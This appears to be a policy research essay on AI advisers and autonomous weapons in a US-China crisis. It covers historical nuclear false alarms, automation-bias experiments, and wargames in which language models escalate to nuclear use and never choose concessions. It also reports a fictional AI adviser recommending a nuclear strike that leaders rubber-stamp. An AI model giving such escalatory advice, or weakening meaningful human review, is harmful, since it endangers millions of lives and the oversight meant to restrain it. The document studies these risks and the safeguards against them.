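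In Johnson's other Taiwan scenario, each side has an AI adviser. He calls it a "flash war", although people approve every attack. The American adviser, SPRS, is a prototype meant for logistics, cyber operations, satellites and energy management. Washington puts it into service before engineers have finished testing it, and Beijing responds with a similar system called SIAS. After a collision at sea starts the crisis, leaders accept their systems' advice three times.

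| Time | Advice | Decision | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:20 | SPRS reports a serious threat and recommends a show of force | **Accepted:** at 7:25 the White House sends an autonomous bomber over the strait | 5 minutes |
| 7:40 | SIAS raises its estimate of the danger of an American first strike | None mentioned | Not applicable |
| 7:45 | SIAS recommends a limited conventional strike on American forces in the Pacific | **Accepted:** Chinese military leaders authorise it at 7:50 | 5 minutes |
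| 7:55 | SPRS warns of the attack and recommends a limited nuclear response | **Accepted:** Washington authorises nuclear use | Not stated |

In the story, the nuclear exchange kills millions of people before the two sides stop. Investigators take comfort that neither side used fully autonomous weapons, but having a person in the loop each time made no difference.

The five-minute decisions are harder to believe. No missile is in the air when the White House sends the bomber or when the Chinese commanders order their strike, so nothing physical forces either decision within five minutes. The Chinese fear a disarming attack mainly because SIAS detected more traffic between American headquarters. Some of that traffic may well have been about the bomber, and an officer in Beijing who recognized this possibility would have had a good reason to wait.

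In a footnote, Johnson allows that commanders might have bought time and averted the war, but says he has no space to explore that outcome. He therefore assumes that leaders under pressure would accept the advice, which is the claim that needs evidence.

### Three false alarms

The best real evidence comes from three occasions when warning systems wrongly reported a nuclear attack.

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado, at the Pentagon and at other command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and learned that none had detected a launch. The check took about six minutes. By then fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not on board.

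At about 2:30 a.m. on 3 June 1980, American screens showed submarine-launched missiles, which could have hit coastal targets within about ten minutes. The number of missiles kept changing, and screens at different headquarters disagreed. Bomber crews started their engines while officers checked with the sensor stations, whose sensors had again detected nothing. The false warning came from a faulty computer chip, worth less than a dollar, that had been writing twos in place of zeros.

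The third alarm came on 26 September 1983, in a bunker near Moscow. A new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he reported a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that he didn't trust the new system, but he admitted that he had been far from certain. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, but it was too early for them to detect any missiles. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

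The duty officers who doubted these alarms knew how their equipment could fail, but a senior adviser was less sceptical about one of them. Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, writes in his memoir *From the Shadows* (1996) that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, one night to report 220 Soviet missiles. In a second call, the number rose to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he was a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. Writers disagree about whether this was the 1979 alarm or the 1980 one, though the hour fits 1980 better.

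Brzezinski believed the president would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. His story suggests that senior officials can stop an escalation when someone below them has found a reason to doubt the machine, but may have little reason to doubt it on their own.

### Why survival can't give a failure rate

People stopped all three false alarms, but three alarms are too few to rule out a high risk, and so are the four clashes between nuclear powers. If each alarm had carried a 63% chance of a nuclear launch, there would still have been about a 5% chance that all three ended harmlessly.

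Even this calculation is too generous, because the three cases are not a random sample. A launch in 1979 might have left nobody to compile the list. To the extent that only survivors can keep records, the records will look reassuring however high the risk was. *AI Arms and Influence*, a 2026 paper by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, raises the same difficulty about the taboo against using nuclear weapons, which may look stronger than it is because no crisis has yet broken it.

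The three alarms also came when the two sides were not fighting each other, although relations in September 1983 were very bad. A US Senate report published in October 1980 counted 151 false alarms in 18 months, four of which led commanders to raise the readiness of bombers or missiles. The chance of such a serious false alarm on any given day was therefore about 0.7%. If the chance of a real attack on a quiet day was one in 100,000, and a real attack would always set off an alarm, an officer who saw an alarm could be more than 99% sure that it was false.

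Now suppose that a war over Taiwan has raised the chance of an attack that day to 10%. If the equipment is no worse than before, the chance that an alarm is real becomes:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0073) ≈ 94%

The same officer looking at the same screen would now have good reason to believe what it shows. But if a second, independent sensor that misses only one real attack in a hundred shows nothing, the chance of an attack falls to about 13%. The government in the earlier example strikes first once it thinks an attack is more than 60% likely, so the second sensor would prevent a nuclear war.

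Petrov's best argument would also be weaker in Johnson's scenario. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, but SPRS recommends a limited nuclear strike. An officer who expected such strikes couldn't dismiss five missiles as too few to be a real attack.

### Experiments on trust in machine advice

Automation bias is accepting a machine's advice too readily, and algorithm aversion is rejecting it too readily. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn looked for both among 9,000 people in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer.

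*Automation bias rates in military AI decision-making scenarios* (2026), a set of research notes, describes a study in which people with very little experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little more relied on it too much, and those with a lot struck a better balance. At the peak of this over-reliance, known as automation bias, participants switched their answers to match the AI's 25 to 29% of the time. A short introduction to AI could therefore make an official more likely to follow bad advice than no introduction would.

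Soldiers seem to be better than the public at rejecting mistaken AI advice. Another experiment gave a similar task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with members of the public in several countries. Defense One (2026) reported that the cadets were less than half as likely to trust mistaken advice and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI. West Point had made the relationship between humans and machines its academic theme for 2024–25, so its cadets may be better prepared than most serving officers.

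*Black Box Warfare*, published in July 2026, comes closer to real operations. In its experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a detailed replica of a real AI targeting aid. They tended to distrust the aid, especially when an attack would cause heavy collateral damage, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with what Israeli officers told Yuval Abraham, that they spent about 20 seconds on each target. The two accounts could both be true if people are careful in an experiment but hurry when a commander wants more targets, though the experiments can't show that.

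Distrust grew with the likely harm, which is encouraging because no attack would do more harm than a nuclear one. However, these experiments tested advice about targets. The Chinese leaders in Johnson's scenario have to judge a claim about American intentions, which is harder to check than the identity of an aircraft. Distrust can also weaken restraint, since an officer who ignores software when it reports an attack might also ignore it when it correctly reports a false alarm.

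### Language models as national leaders

Other researchers have used language models instead of people to play the leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, drew attention to this method. In its simulations, five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, ran eight imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate, sometimes abruptly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

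In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* summarises the study as finding that the models were significantly more aggressive than people and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Lamparth's team also found considerable agreement between the models and the experts on the broad course of action. But the models barely changed their choices when the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, which makes such simulations a poor substitute for a particular president.

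In Payne's more elaborate simulation, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, even just a threat, there was a 5 to 15% chance that an accident would escalate it by one to three steps, and only that model would be told.

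At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, in 20 of the 21 games. Threats of strategic nuclear attack, aimed at cities, appeared in 76% of games. After one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

The models behaved very differently in games with a deadline.

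| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Share of all games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

(The wins exclude games that a model played against itself.)

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back and lost. Its highest move in a typical game was to deploy tactical nuclear weapons near the front. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game, and its typical highest move was around the level of a threat to destroy cities. Its opponents had come to expect restraint and did not predict the change. A government that tested such a model only in slow, open-ended exercises would underestimate how aggressive the model's advice would be in an emergency.

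Deadlines may not have caused all of this, because Payne used them only in particular scenarios. In the instructions for one, hesitating meant "total annihilation" and success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat meant the end of the regime. In the scenarios without a deadline, the threat was a loss of allies or status. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's. Doing so would require running the same scenario with and without a time limit.

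### What the critics say

The rules of Payne's game reward escalation. The side that chooses the more extreme action in a turn generally gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. If both sides launch a full nuclear attack in the same turn, the game ends in mutual destruction, but if only one side does, it can win. The models didn't see the numbers behind these rules, but they saw who gained territory each turn, so they could learn that escalating worked.

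League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) suggests how much a wargame's rules affect its outcome. In their game, language models led two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. The models avoided war when they set their own aims, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only after League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times. They also let the models write their own moves, whereas Payne had them choose from a menu, so they can't say which difference from Payne's game mattered. They estimate that a few hundred runs with a single model could show which one did.

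Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, blame the training data. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. A model trained on such texts would learn a tougher version of statecraft than leaders discuss in private. League and Dawson noticed a related problem in games about Napoleon, where France always invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. The model seemed to be reproducing history instead of responding to the game.

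Payne anticipates the charge that his Cold War setting primed the models. He replies that every model played both sides, and that the same setting produced three very different styles of play. This is a fair answer to the claim that the setting dictated each move, but the setting could still have made all three models more aggressive than they would otherwise have been.

Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, which the accident rule escalated to strategic nuclear war. The LessWrong forum post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that both games then ended at once, so GPT-5.2 had no chance to respond to the accident. Payne reports the accidents but also writes that GPT "proved willing" to go to that level, which his data don't support.

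Panda and Reddie's broadest objection is that games between models reveal nothing about how people would fight a nuclear war. Payne partly agrees. He presents his results as evidence about "machine psychology", says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and wants researchers to calibrate simulations against human behaviour before relying on them. League and Dawson reply that people and AI systems may make future decisions together, so the AI's part is worth studying. They concede that calibration is difficult, because two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war that researchers could compare the results with.

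### From a simulated president to a real officer

A game in which a model plays a president shows how the model acts when given a goal, a deadline and a list of options. In Johnson's scenario, an officer reads a machine's advice and decides whether to follow it. Suppose software recommends a strike in 60% of crises and officers follow that recommendation one time in ten. Then 6% of crises would lead to strikes. Payne's games give some evidence of how often software would recommend a strike, and the experiments with soldiers give some evidence of how often officers would follow the recommendation, but both tested situations so unlike a real crisis that nobody should multiply their results.

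The simulations may be more useful as a warning that an officer might not be shown a way to back down. Payne's models never chose a concession, though the concessions available ranged from a symbolic gesture to a ceasefire and withdrawal. An advisory system that also avoided concessions might offer an officer only three strikes of different sizes. Even if he distrusted the software, he could pick the smallest strike and believe that he had restrained it. A caveat in the advice might not help much either. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and, in the same turn, threatened to destroy cities.

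The Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggests that an AI adviser could help leaders in a crisis by challenging their assumptions and checking that they have considered every major alternative. This seems plausible for a system instructed to look for ways out of the crisis. Payne's games don't test it, because the models in them made the leader's choice rather than advising a leader.

Armed forces already use software to prepare decisions. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that the Pentagon is giving nuclear operations lower priority as it adopts AI for planning and intelligence analysis, including in recent operations in Iran. This makes Johnson's SPRS less likely to appear soon as a nuclear adviser. But in both of his scenarios, conventional strikes come first, and this kind of software could shape them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*,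 note that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover systems that recommend targets or rank courses of action for a commander. The directive therefore wouldn't have required SPRS to go through its tests.

### When a late decision counts as review

The false alarms suggest that a leader's approval counts as review only if the leader can check the warning against evidence from a separate source, and has time to do so before acting. The officers in 1979 met that standard in six minutes because they could call the sensor stations; another hour with the same screen would not have let them check the warning. Leaders must also find it tolerable not to retaliate. The fighter and bomber responses to the American alarms gave commanders an option short of retaliation that they could reverse once they knew the truth.

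By this standard, neither five-minute approval in Johnson's adviser scenario counts as a review. Nobody in the White House or Beijing consults a second source, although nothing forces them to hurry. Leaders can also give up time to review in advance, as the players in RAND's wargame did when they gave their machines more freedom to act in order to look determined.

Officials would have a better chance to review the raid on Yulin in the distress-signal story. They would know without software that the carrier was crippled, and no incoming missile would force them to answer within minutes. They could ask who ordered the attack and what the submarines at Yulin mean to Beijing, and they could choose a different target. That would be a genuine review of the raid, even if they still misjudged how China would respond. But the drones would already have attacked the carrier, so officials could choose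 only how to respond, with thousands of American sailors aboard a crippled ship and the public waiting.

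## Ways to interrupt the chain

A false distress call leads to an attack only if every link in the chain works, so a navy can prevent the attack by breaking any link. But any safeguard will sometimes block a genuine call too, and the navy may lose a vehicle or miss a threat. To see how serious those consequences might be, suppose an AUV reports that a destroyer is attacking it, and the nearest armed drone is 40 kilometres away.

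### Checking the signal

The receiver first needs to verify that the call came from the AUV, usually with an authentication code. The AUV and the receiver hold the same secret key. The AUV's software uses the key and the message to calculate a short tag, which it sends with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the tags differ. A 32-bit tag has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a forger without the key who tried a new one every two seconds would need more than a century, on average, to find the right one.

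The forger could still record a genuine call and replay it during a crisis. To prevent this, the AUV can add a number that rises by one with each message, and the receiver ignores any message whose number it has already received. With 16 bits for the number, the two additions take 0.6 seconds to send at the usual speed of JANUS, NATO's underwater messaging standard.

Managing the keys takes more work than sending the tags. A rival can lift a vehicle out of the water, as China did with an American glider in 2016, and may be able to extract its key. Each vehicle therefore needs its own key, which the navy can cancel without cutting off the others. If one vehicle in 100 had the wrong key, two in a fleet of 200 would get no response when they called for help.

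When a check fails, the software should do nothing. Under this rule, if the authentication code on an autonomous underwater vehicle broke, the navy would at worst lose the vehicle. For the Patriot crew in 2003, by contrast, a failed check made the British Tornado look more like an enemy.

Authentication doesn't catch a false report that a vehicle sends by mistake, so the navy could also require a second vehicle to confirm the report. The imaginary fleet of 200 vehicles sends 144 false threat reports in a 30-day month and also meets 30 real threats. If each vehicle has four neighbours, and each neighbour has a 30% chance of detecting the same ship within ten minutes, at least one will confirm a real threat 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), and the fleet will ignore about seven real threats a month. If a neighbour makes the same mistake in one false report in ten, the fleet will also act on about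 14 false reports a month.

### Looking before attacking

A simpler safeguard is to limit what the message can trigger. A distress call could send a drone to look at the destroyer or tell nearby AUVs to withdraw, but an attack would need a commander's approval.

The AUV would probably be lost even without this rule. The drone needs 12 minutes to arrive at 200 kilometres per hour, while a torpedo travelling at 40 knots from 2 kilometres away would reach the AUV in less than two. Permission to attack at once would let the drone retaliate, or perhaps protect others nearby, but only a drone already circling overhead could save the AUV.

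The flight also gives the commander a different kind of evidence, since a camera is unlikely to produce the same errors as a sonar. If the drone's pictures lead to the right conclusion 95% of the time, the number of reports for the month falls as follows.

| Stage | False reports remaining | Real threats remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The fleet sends its reports | 144 | 30 |
| A second vehicle confirms them | 14 | 23 |
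| A drone takes a look | 1 | 22 |

The commander would have to judge fewer than one case a day, nearly all of them real, which leaves plenty of time for human review. But eight real threats a month would never reach him. A navy with drones to spare could skip the second vehicle and send a drone to check every report, which would take about six flights a day. The commander would then see 28 or 29 of the 30 real threats, along with seven false ones. The rates are all invented, and fog or enemy fighters would make the pictures worse, but a real fleet would also have to choose between flying more drones and missing more threats.

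An AUV that withdraws by diving and staying quiet also stops watching, so a rival who learned the rule could clear a strait of AUVs by imitating an attack. In a war, if an AUV finds a carrier about to launch its aircraft, waiting a few minutes for approval could do far more harm than losing the AUV.

### Limits on the attack itself

A commander who approves an attack can still limit where it happens, how long the permission lasts and how many times the drone may fire. A drone that can fly for two and a half hours at 200 kilometres per hour can reach a target 500 kilometres away. In the Taiwan Strait, that range would put both coasts within reach of a mistaken attack.

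But the limits can't be too tight. Suppose the commander confines the drone to a square 20 kilometres across, with the destroyer in the middle. At 30 knots the destroyer leaves the square in 11 minutes, just before the drone arrives. Doubling the width gives the drone another 11 minutes to find the destroyer, but quadruples the area in which it could hit the wrong ship. Limiting the drone to one engagement hampers the mission less. If the drone misses, the commander has to approve a second attack, and by then he has seen the result of the first.

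The drone also needs a safe default for when it loses contact. The Golden Horde bombs flew to a fail-safe point when their instructions didn't arrive. A drone could fly home, but it needs a sensible route, because a swarm that crosses a carrier's bow on its way home may look like it is attacking the carrier.

Jamming would disable a force that always broke off when it lost contact. A milder rule would let a drone finish attacking a target that a person had already chosen, but not start an attack because of a new message. This would keep most of the benefit that Ukrainian units get from automatic guidance. It would also have stopped the Little Dragons, which started something new after losing contact. But the navy would give up targets that appeared during the jamming, and an invasion might bring many.

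### A circuit breaker for weapons

A circuit breaker is a rule or device that halts automated responses until a person decides whether they may continue. It acts on the cascade, while the measures described so far act on a single call or attack.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a way to interrupt the chain across a whole battlefield. Governments would agree on an "escalation metric" that combined the growth in the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. If the metric rose too fast, every autonomous weapon and every AI system that advises commanders would pause or scale back its offensive actions. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

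Nobody controls a battlefield the way an exchange controls its market, so a treaty would have to require the device in every country's weapons. The choice of measures is also a problem. An invasion of Taiwan would raise all three on its first morning, so a government planning an invasion would never install the device. But two swarms a kilometre apart could destroy each other before any of the measures had moved much.

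A navy could build a simpler breaker on its own that counts only its own automatic attacks. Suppose each Blue attack triggers two Red ones and each Red attack triggers 0.6 Blue ones, so the exchange grows. If Blue's drones pause after three attacks, Red will make about six in reply and then have nothing left to respond to. The drawback is that Blue suffers those six attacks and answers with only three until somebody lifts the pause. If Red's drones also set each other off, Blue will suffer more attacks.

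Drones that have lost contact can't keep a shared count of automatic attacks, but the navy can give out permissions before take-off. In a group of 12 armed drones, three might each carry permission for one automatic attack, and the other nine would have to wait for a person's approval. Jamming can't raise the total above three, because the limit doesn't depend on anyone sending an order to stop. If the enemy shoots down one of those three drones, its permission is lost.

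I know of no navy that has described such a device in public.

### Rules for encounters at sea

A navy can adopt all of these measures alone, but it would still have to interpret the other side's machines. Rival navies have agreed on rules for their encounters before. In May 1967, after years of American and Soviet ships harassing each other, the American destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972.

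The agreement limits behaviour but not weapons. Ships must stay far enough apart to avoid a collision, but the text sets no fixed distance. Captains may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, and pilots may not make mock attacks on them. Each side gives three to five days' notice of activities at sea that could endanger ships or aircraft. Officers from the two navies also meet every year to review incidents. The agreement helped reduce accidents and reckless behaviour by captains, but it did not prevent confrontations that were ordered deliberately. In February 1988, Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

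The agreement doesn't cover uncrewed vessels, because it defines a warship as a vessel with an officer in command and a crew under naval discipline. It also restricts "aircraft" to crewed ones. China isn't a party to the agreement.

In 2014, 21 navies, including China's, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea in the Chinese port of Qingdao. The code supplies standard radio phrases and advises captains not to point weapons or fire-control radars at ships they meet. It is voluntary, and its drafters had crewed ships in mind. An autonomous underwater vehicle at a depth of 100 metres, for example, won't receive a radio call. A navy could program its drone boats to follow the code and would probably benefit, since a boat that behaves predictably is less likely to alarm anyone.

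*AI and International Stability* (2021), a CNAS report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposes an international autonomous incidents agreement that would borrow from the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set rules of behaviour for autonomous vehicles, have states share information about deployments in disputed areas, and give militaries a way to consult each other when something goes wrong. Separately, Horowitz and Scharre suggest marking autonomous vehicles and keeping them out of certain areas.

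Such an agreement might require drone boats to stay 2 kilometres from crewed warships, and to stop and show a particular light if they break down. A destroyer captain would then have a standard of normal behaviour for drone boats, which Tom Shugart's wargame showed was missing. The agreement might also ban automatic attacks in response to the loss of an uncrewed vehicle. Software would probably follow such rules more consistently than a captain, who might break them out of irritation.

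Navies have reasons to hesitate over rules for encounters, though. A captain who knows that a drone boat must stay 2 kilometres away can herd it by steering towards it. The more precisely a state describes what its machines will do, the easier they are to exploit. The rules also help mainly before fighting starts. In Johnson's story, China has already invaded Taiwan, and at that point nobody expects a torpedo drone to keep its distance from an enemy carrier.

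### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi and President Trump reached what sounds like a broader understanding when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides agree "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

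VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that this promise appears in no written statement from the talks. A Czech article, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. The article also raises the question of whether a person would have to approve each attack or only the operation as a whole. In Johnson's story, if approving the operation is enough, the drones can attack the carrier without breaking the promise, because Xi ordered the invasion.

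The two governments have also promised to warn each other about AI accidents. In September 2026 they announced "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, a phrase that ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from both sides. They held a first dialogue on AI that month as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next one. Ten days before that date, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. It isn't clear whether the November meeting took place or whether the channel is working yet.

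Even a working channel might not suit an attack by drones. Analysts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect it to deal with cases such as an AI agent that breaks into foreign websites, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Bessent and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first dialogue, and neither is a military commander. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, raises a more basic problem. If AI agents got into sensitive systems in either country, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this wasn't a deliberate attack. Even with a working channel, Beijing would have the same trouble showing that an attack by the torpedo drones wasn't deliberate.

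The armed forces have their own lines of communication. In September the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that naval officers met later that month to review how both sides follow a separate set of rules for encounters in the air and at sea. These naval meetings are the natural place to discuss uncrewed vehicles, though the Global Times report doesn't mention any.

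A hotline helps only if somebody answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. An agreement could name particular officers and set a time limit for answering, but it couldn't make a government talk if that government had decided silence was useful.

### Votes and treaty talks at the United Nations

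Most governments want rules that go further. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. Russia voted against it, and the United States voted against the 2025 version. In autumn 2026, 163 states supported a call to negotiate an instrument, according to a statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The General Assembly also passed a resolution in 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, with more than 110 states in favor and the United States and Russia against. General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, so these votes mainly measure opinion.

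A treaty could come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that already restricts mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that government experts had already agreed on possible elements of such an instrument. They will now also recommend whether it should be binding.

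About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so one objection can be enough to block a new rule, even if it comes from a state that would have to change its weapons to comply.

Even a strong treaty might not cover this chain. The campaign for a treaty grew out of the laws of war, which protect civilians and limit suffering. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably and to restrict the others. A drone that attacks a warship targets an object, and warships are lawful targets in wartime. The attack could comply with every rule about civilians and still start a nuclear crisis. The restrictions would help more than the bans, because the ICRC has long recommended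 limits on the area, duration and scale of an autonomous weapon's use, similar to those a cautious commander would set.

### What a promise about nuclear launch leaves out

The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision at the end of the chain, which people already make in Johnson's distress-signal story. It doesn't cover the drones, the relay or the rule that connects them, because these belong to conventional forces.

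In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Today, 2026), Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, calls human control of nuclear launch necessary but insufficient. He worries, among other things, that autonomous weapons could attack sites connected with nuclear forces and provoke a nuclear reply. He writes that India made such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan, but he gives no details, and no public evidence shows that a machine chose a nuclear target in that war. He suggests that nuclear states discuss adding automated "firebreaks" to their command systems to block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation.

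Nobody can list in advance which automated actions will be dangerous, so a firebreak has to work without such a list. Limiting automatic attacks by location is a reasonable substitute. The United States could forbid its drones to attack automatically within 200 kilometres of Yulin, China's submarine base on Hainan, while still letting people order attacks there. The circle would cover about 126,000 square kilometres, much of it land. Chinese warships might shelter inside it from automatic attack, but that seems a small drawback if the rule stops a false distress call from triggering an automatic attack near China's missile submarines. China could make the same promise about American submarine bases, and would give up almost nothing while its drones can't reach them.

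Such talks don't look close. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI after Shenzhen without giving details, and a meeting there with Xi and Vladimir Putin produced only an agreement to keep discussing nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### Cheating, and the cost of pausing first

The usual objection to agreements on military software is that nobody can verify them. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether it will respond to a distress call by watching or attacking. Even if a government let them read the code, it could load a different version the next day. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law cites the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban as a precedent for its circuit breaker. But that body deals with stockpiles and factories, which are much harder to replace overnight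 than software.

The 1972 agreement worked without inspections because it regulated things that the other navy could see. A rival can also see whether a drone keeps its distance from warships or stays out of an area, but it can't see how the drone responds to losing contact unless someone jams it. States could therefore put the rules that rivals can check into agreements and adopt the others for their own benefit. For example, a navy has reason to authenticate messages whatever its rival does, because a false distress call can ruin its plan and lead to the loss of its ships.

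In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that a state keep a secret record of each engagement, including what the operator saw and ordered, and deposit a digital fingerprint of it with an outside body. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the record, but any later change to the record would produce a different fingerprint. If a rival challenged one attack, the state could open only that record and prove that nobody had edited it since the deposit. This would have given Beijing only limited help after the attack on the carrier, because a fingerprint can't show that the record was honest to begin with. The torpedo drones also never got home, and a drone that is out of contact can't deposit anything until it does.

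The other objection is that whoever pauses first loses. An aggressor could trip a rival's circuit breaker with decoys and attack during the pause, or keep its aggression just below the level that triggers the breaker. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law replies that designers could make the metric sensitive to subtler aggression and let defenders respond in proportion. It also accepts that a defender might lose a skirmish, but considers that better than a wider war. That is much easier to accept when the loss is a patrol boat than in a conflict over Taiwan, where the opening skirmish might decide whether an invasion force gets ashore.

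The exemption for defensive weapons also carries some risk, since the gun that hit the *Missouri* was defensive. But a gun that shoots at incoming missiles can't reach an enemy's coast, so exempting such weapons is much less risky than exempting every counterattack.

The danger of pausing automatic attacks depends mostly on how far apart the two sides' forces are. In ten minutes, a drone flying at 200 kilometres per hour covers 33 kilometres, about a quarter of the way across the Taiwan Strait at its narrowest. A commander on the far side could halt automatic attacks for those ten minutes, find out what was happening, and still have most of the drone's flight in which to respond. If his swarm were a kilometre from the other side's, he could lose every drone in it during the same pause. He would do better to move it back before a crisis, while the other side still has time to see that he is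 backing away.
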